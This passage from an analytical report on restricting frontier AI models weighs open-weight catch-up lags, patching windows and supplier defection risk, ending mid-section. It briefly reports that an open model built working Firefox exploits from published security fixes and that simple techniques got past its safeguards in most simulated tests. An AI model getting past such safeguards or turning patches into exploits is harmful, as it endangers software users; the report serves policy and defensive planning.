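A regime fails at the first adequate open release, so the average lag across developers overestimates how long it will last. Suppose three open developers will each independently match a restricted model after four to ten months, with every date in that range equally likely. Each developer takes seven months on average, but the first match arrives after an average of five and a half. With six developers, the first arrives after just under five. Epoch and AISI already track the leading open models, so their figures include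 most of this effect, and an assessor shouldn't subtract it again. But Epoch also averages the lag over time, so its figure combines quick catch-ups with slow ones.

The lag also has to be measured in the domain the regime restricts. A regime that restricts hacking ability would have overestimated how much time it had by two months if it had planned on GLM-5.2's overall lag instead of its cyber lag.

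An assessor should not simply adopt the shortest published lag, because with enough noisy tests some open model will appear to have caught up by chance. A short lag is credible if someone other than the developer ran the test, the test measures what the regime restricts, and a second evaluator gets a similar result. The four-month cyber lag for GLM-5.2 meets all three conditions, since AISI and CAISI both found it using different tests. **An assessor of a cyber restriction should therefore plan on four months** and use seven, from AISI's tests of long attacks and Epoch's cyber index, as the favourable case. No comparable series exists for restrictions on biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

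The lag that matters for security can be shorter than four months, because an open model can be good enough for an attack before it equals the restricted one. Epoch AI lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on the cyber index, built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. If a regime is meant to prevent attacks of this kind, the relevant capability level is below Mythos Preview's, and open models reach it sooner.

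After the largest open-weight models catch up with the frontier, models small enough to run on a home computer take longer to do so. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that these smaller models match the frontier within a year. The extra delay gives little protection, since an attacker can rent machines big enough to run the larger models.

An observed lag runs until the day the open model is released, so it already includes the months its developer spent training it, testing it and deciding whether to release it. If GLM-5.2 was four months behind and Z.ai usually takes a month to prepare a release, adding that month to make five would count it twice. An adjustment for release delay is needed only if the usual delay changes. If Z.ai began to hold models back for three months instead of one, the lag would grow by two months.

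The same double counting can occur with the defection rate, λ, the yearly chance that a supplier able to defect does so. This rate applies from the time a supplier has a capable model, which may be well before it publishes. An assessor who assumes that Z.ai becomes able to defect only after the full observed lag, and then allows more time for it to decide, has counted the decision twice. The lag also depends on which end date is used. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so it trailed by 5.3 months as a product and 5.7 as an open-weight model.

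### Large jumps and withheld models

None of these series shows how long open developers take to catch up after an unusually large advance by closed ones. AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from before those jumps, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether later open models will make a similar jump.

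Simple arithmetic suggests that the lag would grow. Suppose leaders and followers both improve by 14 points a year and the followers are five months behind. The leader then releases a model 7 points above its trend. At their old pace, the followers need another six months to gain those 7 points, so they match the new model after 11 months. For the first five months, however, evaluators would still measure a five-month lag, because each new open model would match a closed model from before the jump. The backward figure is therefore least informative just after the kind of advance that leads a developer to restrict a model.

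Followers may speed up after a jump in capability, because they learn from it what is possible and where to look. The forecasts that put Moonshot and Z.ai about nine months behind Mythos Preview on the general index fall between the usual lag and the longer one expected if followers kept their old pace. The cyber evidence on GLM-5.3 is inconclusive, because *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes it as similar to Mythos Preview, while Epoch's cyber index places it lower. Four months remains the safer figure to plan with until more open models have had time to catch up.

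Withholding the best models could also lengthen the lag by slowing distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking. That would make sense if Moonshot had trained it on outputs from public versions of Claude, which refuse many hacking requests. But nobody has observed a long period in which every leading developer withheld its best model.

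Withholding models also distorts the measured lag. Epoch can score a model only if enough public benchmark results exist for it. If closed developers stop releasing their strongest models, the published lag will shrink towards zero as open models catch up with the closed models that were released, even if the unreleased ones are pulling further ahead. CAISI could compare GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview because it had access to both. Once the best models are restricted, an assessor has to rely on evaluators with that kind of access.

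## Working out how long a restriction must last

The lag to plan on for a cyber restriction is four months. That is ample time to repair one flaw in one program, but far too little to repair every serious flaw in the world's software. The required window, W, depends on how much of that software the restriction is meant to protect.

### The Oracle's Gambit

In July 2026, Landolt and colleagues published a game-theoretic model to calculate how long a developer should keep a new AI model from attackers. It is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader, here the developer, commits to a choice and the others respond. The developer chooses the number of weeks, h, during which only defenders have the new AI model and attackers have only the previous one. If h is 0, both sides get the new model on the same day. The developer can also embargo it, so that neither side gets it during the 48 weeks of the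 game.

The attacker and the defender then race in weekly rounds. Theorists call this a stochastic game because moves succeed or fail partly by chance. Each step has its own probability of success per attempt, κ (kappa), and takes 1/κ weeks on average. The average time for a series of steps is the sum of their 1/κ values.

| Chance of success per weekly attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
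|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a shipped patch into an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Mythos Preview is better at every step, but it helps attackers most. The chance of building an exploit nearly doubles, while the chance of testing a patch successfully rises by just over a quarter. Shipping a tested patch always takes one week. For a single flaw, these probabilities give the following average times, excluding attacks that start from a shipped patch.

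| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead, from a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender a week and a half ahead.

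Shipping the patch doesn't end the danger, because users still have to install it. An attacker with a working exploit can strike every week, and each strike does

**damage = d × (1 − share of users who have installed the patch).**

The model sets d, the damage when nobody has installed the fix, at 1. The share who have installed it rises by about 11 percentage points a week after it ships and reaches 100% after nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues based that pace on a security firm's estimate that software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw.

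A computer solves the contest backwards. It finds each side's best move in every possible position in the last week, uses those results to find the best moves in the week before, and carries on back to the start. The value of a position to the defender is

**V(now) = −(damage this week) + expected V(next week).**

The defender chooses moves to make V as high as possible, and the attacker chooses moves to make it as low as possible. The developer then compares the possible head starts by calculating

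**U = u − c × h,**

where u is V at the start of the game minus a small charge for each action the defender takes, and c is the cost to the developer of each week's delay. The best head start is the h with the highest U.

When both sides use the same AI model, upgrading it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's loss falls only slightly, from 13.8 units to 13.2. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the loss drops to 9.5 and the attack frequency to 0.26. The finding that the gap between the two sides' models matters much more than the level they share is based on these figures.

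For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best head start is 24 weeks, or 168 days. Compared with immediate release, it cuts the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and reduces the defender's losses by 3.48 units, while the developer loses 1.2 units from the delay. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. The second flaw adds 12 weeks because it doubles the number of patches to write and test, while the defender still gets only one attempt a week.

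### How much to trust the 168 days

The panel that estimated the κ values from benchmark results consisted of five personas, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random to reflect the panel's disagreements. For the step to Mythos Preview, a head start remained the best choice in 95% of these trials, and with one flaw its best length was usually 9 to 15 weeks.

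Those trials varied only the capability rates. No public data show the delay cost, c, so the authors set it at 0.05 units a week, within the range where the best head start is longer than zero but shorter than the whole game. A higher cost would have produced a shorter head start.

The 63 days is also an average, but the model uses it as the time by which every user has installed the patch. If users install a patch at a steady pace and take 63 days on average, the last of them install it after 126 days, so some users would be exposed for longer than the model allows for.

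The 168 days also ends when another week's delay would cost the developer more than it would save the defender, whether or not defenders have finished. At that point attackers still strike about four-fifths as often as they would have done after an immediate release. W runs until the defenders' work is complete, so it could be much longer.

### When a rival arrives first

With only one developer in the game, nothing can cut the head start short. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work, but a simple correction covers the main effect:

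**usable window = the shorter of the chosen window and the time to the first unrestricted equivalent.**

If a developer chooses a 24-week restriction and an open-weight equivalent appears after four months, or about 17 weeks, defenders lose the last seven weeks. If the equivalent takes seven months to appear, they get all 24 weeks.

For Mythos Preview, the 24 weeks would have run from 7 April to 22 September 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judged that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, so it counts as unrestricted. By their assessment, defenders lost three to seven of the 24 weeks. If Epoch's lower rating of GLM-5.3 is right, the window was still open in late September.

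Once a rival releases an unrestricted equivalent, the developer still loses c for each further week of delay, but the delay no longer keeps attackers a generation behind. In the model, the developer should then lift the restriction. A developer that expects such a release soon therefore has reason to plan a shorter restriction, even if defenders need a longer one.

### How quickly people repair software

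In May 2026 Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. That probably understates how long it will take to patch them all, because the average leaves out repairs still under way. Maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Installing a patch usually takes longer than that. CyberScoop reported on a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, in which the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers already exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. The median therefore probably describes the flaws that organisations finished patching, and many others stayed open for longer.

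Other averages vary widely. Edgescan, which also produced the 63-day figure, found that organisations took about 55 days in 2025 to fix serious flaws in applications and the interfaces that connect them. Positive Technologies' *"Security Debt" as the New Reality of Software Development* (2026) cites an average of 243 days across 1.6 million applications, from the testing company Veracode. These studies cover different flaws and organisations, so an assessor should look for one that matches the software the restriction is meant to protect.

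Attackers can move much faster. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed (*AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, 2026).

Publishing a fix can even increase the danger for a while. Open-source developers often make a fix public before the update containing it reaches users, an interval known as the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Firefox experiment, in which GLM-5.3 exploited this gap for about $1,000 a version. Setup cost far more, and the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Both browsers already ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to produce a working Firefox exploit.

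This result shows that *The Oracle's Gambit* is optimistic in assuming that an attacker can learn from a patch only after the defender has shipped it. When software is developed in public, the attacker can start earlier. An assessor should therefore count a flaw as repaired when most users have installed the update, rather than when a maintainer has written the fix.

### The queue of reported flaws

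Landolt and colleagues model at most three flaws at once, because the number of possible positions grows too fast to calculate, but real maintainers face thousands of flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches in the table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list.

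| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about 23 a week. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no new ones. The comparison is slightly rough because Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

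Four years may be too long. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, and many patches for recent reports had probably not been released yet. Some fixes also go uncounted because maintainers release them without announcing them. Many of the flaws are also less serious than Claude rated them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If half the flaws in the queue are serious and maintainers deal with those first, they would finish them in about two years.

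But the queue behind the reports is even longer, with about 28,000 candidates that had neither gone through outside review nor gone straight to a maintainer by November. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's limited human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. The new service sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, so some of the checking falls to people who are already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

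VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, against nearly 12,000 new findings. KIberblick traced the disagreement to definitions. VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The higher figure is more useful for estimating W, because a fix protects users whatever its status in the ledger.

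VulnCheck's criticism of the quality of the reports is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and were still assessing the other nine. Every false report takes up time that a maintainer could have spent on a patch. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller AI-assisted search and checks each finding before reporting it, says that 80% of its 120 reports have led to fixes. More checking before disclosure might therefore shorten W even though it slows reporting.

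The people who install updates also have a queue. Epoch AI (2026) reports that major organisations published around 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly total before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Installation times measured in 2025 may underestimate how long installation takes when so many flaws are published.

### Choosing a figure for cyber restrictions

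An assessor can't estimate W without first deciding which software has to be safe. The best-resourced companies can patch quickly because they own their code and employ people to fix it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using one of Anthropic's security tools patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, with a publicly available model that was less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview.

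For software of this kind, six months is a reasonable estimate:

- One month to search, since most of Glasswing's partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws after a month.
- Three months to write, test and ship the patches, in line with the industry's convention of giving developers 90 days before a flaw becomes public.
- Two months for most users to install them, based on the figures from Verizon and Edgescan.

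Some of these steps overlap, which would shorten the total, but the slowest users take well over two months.

For widely used open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, the queue implies roughly two to four years. Experts interviewed by Axios similarly predicted a gap of two to three years between attackers automating their work and defenders benefiting from AI. Better tools for checking reports and writing patches could shorten this considerably, as could paying more people to maintain the software.

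**An assessor should plan on a W of six months for a short list of critical software, and at least two years for open-source software in general.** Both exceed the four-month lag, and only the six-month figure fits within the more favourable seven-month lag. A restriction that ends early can still help if defenders repair the most dangerous flaws first. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly registered flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. The number may be low partly because many of the flaws became public recently, but it suggests that the order of repair matters a great deal.

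### Why biology may need years

Copying a software patch costs almost nothing, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and delivery. Defenders also can't finish a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has made yet. The first Western approvals of a Covid-19 vaccine came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. That was exceptionally fast, and most people in the world waited longer for a dose.

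Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air, stockpiles of masks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, work against many pathogens. These need building work, money or new laws, so W could easily be several years for a restriction on biological capabilities.

That estimate is far less certain than the ones for software, because there is no comparable record of repairs from which to calculate a pace. It depends mainly on which defence the restriction is meant to allow time for. At a guess, a year might be enough for DNA suppliers to tighten their checks, but even ten years might be too short for most countries to gain the means to produce a new vaccine within weeks.

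## Calculating how many suppliers are too many

An assessor can combine the number of suppliers with estimates of the lag and the required window, W, to get the probability that a restriction lasts. They must also choose the tolerated risk, R, which is the highest probability of defection within W that they will accept. R is a policy choice, and the examples below set it at 20%.

### The simplest case

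Suppose each of N suppliers has the same probability p of defecting before defenders finish, and no supplier's decision affects another's. All of them keep the restriction with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one defection is

**1 − (1 − p)^N.**

If each supplier has a 5% chance of failing (p), the chance that at least one fails is 23% with five suppliers and 40% with ten. If R is the highest acceptable chance of any failure, the maximum number of suppliers is ln(1 − R) divided by ln(1 − p), rounded down. With R at 20%, the maximum is 22 suppliers if p is 1%, four if it is 5%, two if it is 10% and one if it is 20%.

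### Adding time

A supplier that reaches the restricted capability a month before the window closes has less time to defect than one that had it from the start. A defection rate, λ, accounts for this. If a closed supplier that is able to defect does so at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability that it has not defected after t years is e^(−λt). A λ of 0.05 means about a 5% chance of defecting within a year. At higher rates the chance falls further below λ, to 22% when λ is 0.25 and 63% when λ is 1.

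If N closed suppliers all reach the capability a years after the restriction begins, they all hold until the end of the window with probability e^(−Nλ(W − a)). For this to be at least 1 − R,

**N ≤ −ln(1 − R) / [λ(W − a)].**

If W is six months, the estimate for a short list of critical software, and suppliers arrive after one month, then W − a is five months, or 0.417 years. The value of −ln(0.8) is 0.223. Every λ in the table is an assumption; at a λ of 0.05, the limit is 0.223 / (0.05 × 0.417) = 10.7, so the regime can tolerate at most ten suppliers.

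| Assumed λ | Most closed suppliers, W − a of 5 months | W − a of 11 months | W − a of 23 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53 | 24 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A supplier's profit incentives suggest whether its λ is high or low, but they don't give a number.

Suppliers rarely gain the capability at the same time, so each one's λ has to be multiplied by the number of years left in the window when it does. The sum of these products must not exceed −ln(1 − R), which is 0.223 here. Suppose W is twelve months, and Anthropic has the capability from the start, OpenAI after one month and Google after eight. They could then defect during 12, 11 and 4 months respectively, or 2.25 years in total. If we assume λ is 0.05 for each, the sum is 0.11 and the chance of a defection is 11%. The three stay within the 20% limit as long as λ is below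 about 0.1.

### The first release comes sooner

Extra suppliers also bring forward the date of the first release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the ways an attacker could get a substitute for a restricted model, such as theft, distillation or a competitor's release. If each route is independent and has a constant rate, the expected time to the first success is 1 divided by the sum of the rates. With an assumed λ of 0.25 per year for each supplier, the expected time to the first defection is four years with one supplier, two years with two, one year with four and six months with eight. These figures cover only deliberate releases, so an assessor should add a rate for theft if the weights might also be stolen.

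Commey also treats the defenders' finishing time as uncertain, where the formula above uses a fixed W. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and nobody has scheduled a public release, they finish before the first defection with probability

**μ / (μ + Nλ).**

Suppose defenders take six months on average, so μ is 2, and λ is again 0.25. Their chance of finishing first is 89% with one supplier, 80% with two, 67% with four and 50% with eight. Lengthening the official window does little to improve these odds. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year window and a window with no end date then both succeed 11% of the time.

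### Suppliers that publish their weights

A constant λ suits a closed supplier that might one day give up vetting, but not Moonshot or Z.ai, which normally publish their weights. For them, the uncertainty is mainly about when they will have an equivalent model ready, which their observed release lags measure. Let q be the probability that such a supplier publishes an equivalent model within W. If q is 30%, the regime has a 70% chance of surviving one open-weight supplier, a 49% chance with two, 34% with three and 24% with four.

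For example, q is 30% if each supplier is equally likely to publish at any time between three and thirteen months after the restriction begins, because three of those ten months fall inside a six-month window. Three months is the shortest published estimate of the lag, and the forecasts for matching Mythos Preview extend to about twelve and a half months. This is more optimistic than the four-month planning figure for cyber restrictions, under which a six-month window fails even with one supplier.

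### Combining the two groups

With N closed suppliers and M open-weight ones, the chance that the restriction lasts is

**e^(−Nλ(W − a)) × (1 − q)^M.**

This example has three closed suppliers, with an assumed λ of 0.05, and two open-weight suppliers, with the range of dates above. Over six months, there is a 94% chance that all the closed suppliers maintain the restriction and a 49% chance that both open-weight suppliers do. The restriction therefore has a 46% chance of lasting, far below the 80% that an R of 20% requires. The next table changes one input at a time.

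| Change | Chance that the restriction lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| W of 4 months | 78% |
| W of 9 months | 14% |
| W of 12 months | 1% |
| Open-weight releases come 2 months sooner | 23% |
| Open-weight releases come 2 months later | 76% |
| λ of 0.025 | 47% |
| λ of 0.10 | 43% |
| One more closed supplier | 45% |
| One more open-weight supplier | 32% |
| One fewer open-weight supplier | 66% |

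The window, W, and the lag affect the result most, and a one-month change in either has nearly the same effect. But estimates of W vary far more than estimates of the lag, so W is the input to get right first. Doubling λ for the closed suppliers changes the result by only three percentage points.

The number of open-weight suppliers the regime can tolerate therefore changes abruptly with W. With the same three closed suppliers and an R of 20%, the regime could tolerate any number of open-weight suppliers over a three-month window, since none publishes that early. It could tolerate only one over four months and none over five. If R were raised to 50%, it could tolerate one over six months, but not two.

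### When suppliers move together

So far we have assumed that suppliers decide independently, but they don't if a government binds several of them. If five suppliers each have a 5% chance of defecting, the risk that at least one defects is 23% when they are independent. It falls to 14% if three of them can only defect together, and to 5% if that is true of all five. The risk would rise to 25%, the highest possible, if no two suppliers would ever defect in the same circumstances, because the probabilities then add. Independence is therefore close to the worst case when each supplier's chance of defecting is small, and assuming it is safer than counting several suppliers as one when nobody actually binds them.

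A shared promise isn't enough to make several suppliers count as one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that six AI and chip companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026, but that the accord sets no penalties.

The effect also depends on which suppliers a government binds. In the combined example, binding the three closed suppliers raises the chance that the restriction lasts from 46% to 48%. Binding the two open-weight suppliers raises it to 66%, and binding both groups raises it to 69%. These figures assume that the government leaves each supplier's own probability unchanged, which is doubtful. If Beijing bound its developers because it wanted them to publish, and the joint chance of a release within six months rose to 80%, the restriction would have a 19% chance of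 lasting, even though the effective number of suppliers had fallen from five to four.

Suppliers can also be linked more loosely, through shared political conditions. Suppose that in four years out of five, relations between companies and governments are calm and each supplier has a 1% chance of defecting. In the fifth year, a trade dispute or a war raises that chance to 21%. The average is still 5%, but the risk of at least one defection in a year is now 18% for five suppliers and 26% for ten, compared with 23% and 40% if suppliers defected independently. Most of that risk falls in the bad year, when even a group of five has a 69% chance of at least one defection. Commey's model leaves out shocks of this kind, as does any calculation that multiplies separate probabilities.

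### The unilateralist's curse

A supplier can also defect because it sincerely believes that release would do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this becomes more likely as a group grows, even if every member wants what is best for the world. Each member estimates the value of an action with some error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides what happens, even though the group's average estimate may be accurate.

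Suppose releasing a model would be harmful, with a true value of −1 on some scale, and five developers estimate that value at −2.1, −1.6, −0.9, −0.7 and +0.3. The average estimate is correct and four developers would hold back, but the fifth would release the model.

In the paper's calculation, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When the true value is −1, one developer acting alone wrongly releases with probability 16%. Substituting 16% for p in the first formula gives a 29% chance that at least one developer releases when there are two, about 50% when there are four and 82% when there are ten. Better information reduces this risk, because smaller errors lower p. Persuading suppliers to care more about safety doesn't remove it, because these suppliers already care.

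As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways of doing so.

- **Share evidence and discuss it.** This may settle the disagreement, but it takes time, and the evidence itself can be dangerous to pass around.
- **Discount your own estimate.** A developer about to release should ask what the release is worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, because only then does its own decision change anything. In an example where values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and values average zero, each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54. With four agents the threshold is 1. By the same arithmetic, that threshold cuts the chance that four developers wrongly release the −1 model from 50% to 9%. If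 the release were worth +1, at least one of them would still go ahead 94% of the time.
- **Defer to a group decision.** Developers could follow a law or a majority vote, or do what they think a majority would choose. If five developers voted on the −1 model, a majority would wrongly back release about 3% of the time, whereas acting separately they would release it 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national law only moves the problem to the level of national governments, because the country that views the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. American and Chinese developers could each follow their own government's rules, and the more permissive government would still decide the outcome.

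*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect all agents, because rational ones can correct for it. The thresholds in Bostrom and colleagues' paper support this, but the correction requires a supplier to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and the others have to correct too. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that people who defied their contemporaries have often brought about progress. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that a society which already discourages dissent too much could benefit from some unilateral action. This reply doesn't establish how often acting alone is a mistake. The case for caution is strongest for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

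### When more competitors mean less care

The formulas above assume that adding a supplier doesn't change how the others behave. Race models drop that assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0 if they don't mind who wins to 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

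If no team knows its own skill or any other team's, each cuts safety until the gain in its chance of winning equals the added risk. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ ≥ en. The table uses the paper's formulas with e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ of 1: two teams | μ of 1: five teams | μ of 5: two teams | μ of 5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
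| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

In this model only the winner's safety matters, whereas any supplier can end a controlled-access regime. The model still gives a reason to think that each supplier's probability of defecting, p, may depend on the number of suppliers, N. Suppose p is 5% with two suppliers, but competition raises it to 8% with five. The chance that at least one of the five defects is then 34%, compared with 23% if p had stayed at 5%.

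Gan's model, from November 2026, gives a similar result. In it, a lab that speeds up keeps all of its improved chance of winning the market but bears only part of the added danger. Labs put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four or five. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less. Gan fitted the model to the 75% figure, which came from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the direction of the results is more informative than the percentages.

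Open publication makes labs safer in one version of Gan's model. If every lab published all its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. But the model covers danger from developing AI, not from criminals using it, so the result doesn't show that publishing an AI capable of hacking is safe.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms keep racing to artificial general intelligence even when they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. The paper also shows that splitting the same total resources among more firms raises existential risk, because firms move resources from safety to speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which the developers most worried about a rival's weak safeguards are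 the ones that rush ahead.

In another model, from *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can push firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, so an extra competitor could delay a release.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will then prefer to stop too. The argument extends to any number of firms. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or trust too little in each other's rationality, they may race until disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that two profit-seeking firms can pause without a government,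 as long as neither is ahead and their technology isn't too far beyond what is safe.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, but firms in the two models learn different things at different times. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose once, and a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, firms respond to each other over time and learn that a rival has stopped. A controlled-access regime is closer to the second model, so suppliers should gain more from proof that the others are still vetting users than from news of how capable the others' models are.

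None of these models gives the number of suppliers a restriction can tolerate. Commey's comes closest, by adding up the routes to a substitute.

### How the calculation misleads

The formulas' answers look exact, but they depend on guesses. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.25 lowers the limit from 10.7 suppliers to 2.1, and nobody can currently say which value is closer to the truth. Commey's results also depend heavily on the inputs chosen. Across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, controlled access was the best policy in 18% of cases, but this fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32% when he widened them. An assessor should therefore report the answer for a range of inputs and say which plausible change would reverse it.

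Rates based on a handful of events are almost as uncertain as guesses. Suppose three closed suppliers have each vetted users for eight months without a defection, for a total of two supplier-years. That is a little more experience than the schemes of 2026 provide. If λ were 1.5, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no defections, so the record doesn't rule out any rate below 1.5 at 95% confidence. With a five-month exposure, the regime could tolerate ten suppliers if λ were 0.05 but none if it were 1.5. Observing a single defection would hardly help, because the estimate would then be 0.5 a year, with a 95% range from about 0.01 to 2.8.

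Counting the same delay twice can make a regime look much safer than it is. If an open-weight developer's observed lag is four months and W is six months, the restriction should fail after four months. But an assessor who sets a to four months and then applies a λ of 1 to the remaining two months gets an 85% chance of success.

If an assessor bases q on the lag of the best open-weight model and then raises (1 − q) to the number of developers, they count competition among developers twice and make the regime look weaker than it is.

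## Testing the estimate on restricted AI models, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI restricted its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. Each time, an outsider published the weights of a rival model about four and a half months later. Two cases are too few to confirm the estimates of the lag and the required window, but they can show whether an input was badly wrong. They also show how much the result depends on which models an assessor accepts as equivalent.

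### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture, on 6 April 2022. It gave the model to a small group of artists, researchers and other trusted users and put everybody else on a waiting list. It also filtered requests because it was worried about fake photographs of real people and violent and sexual images. In May Google announced a comparable model, Imagen, but didn't release it to the public.

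On 22 August, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement, the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. The model ran on a good home graphics card, and users could delete its safety filter from the code. OpenAI ended its waiting list on 28 September.

The regime failed the first test on 22 August, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an unrestricted equivalent. Stability AI had never agreed to hold anything back, and Google's restraint made no difference. The second test is whether a participating supplier dropped its restrictions. OpenAI did so on 28 September, when it stopped choosing its users, although it kept its filters. Stable Diffusion may only have hastened a decision OpenAI would have made anyway, since OpenAI credited better safety systems and had already begun inviting a million people from its waitlist in July.

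Nobody can apply the third test, whether defenders had finished their work, because OpenAI never named any work to be completed during the restriction, and fake photographs cannot be fixed with a patch. A developer that sets no required window can still give defenders more time, but nobody can tell afterwards whether it was enough.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

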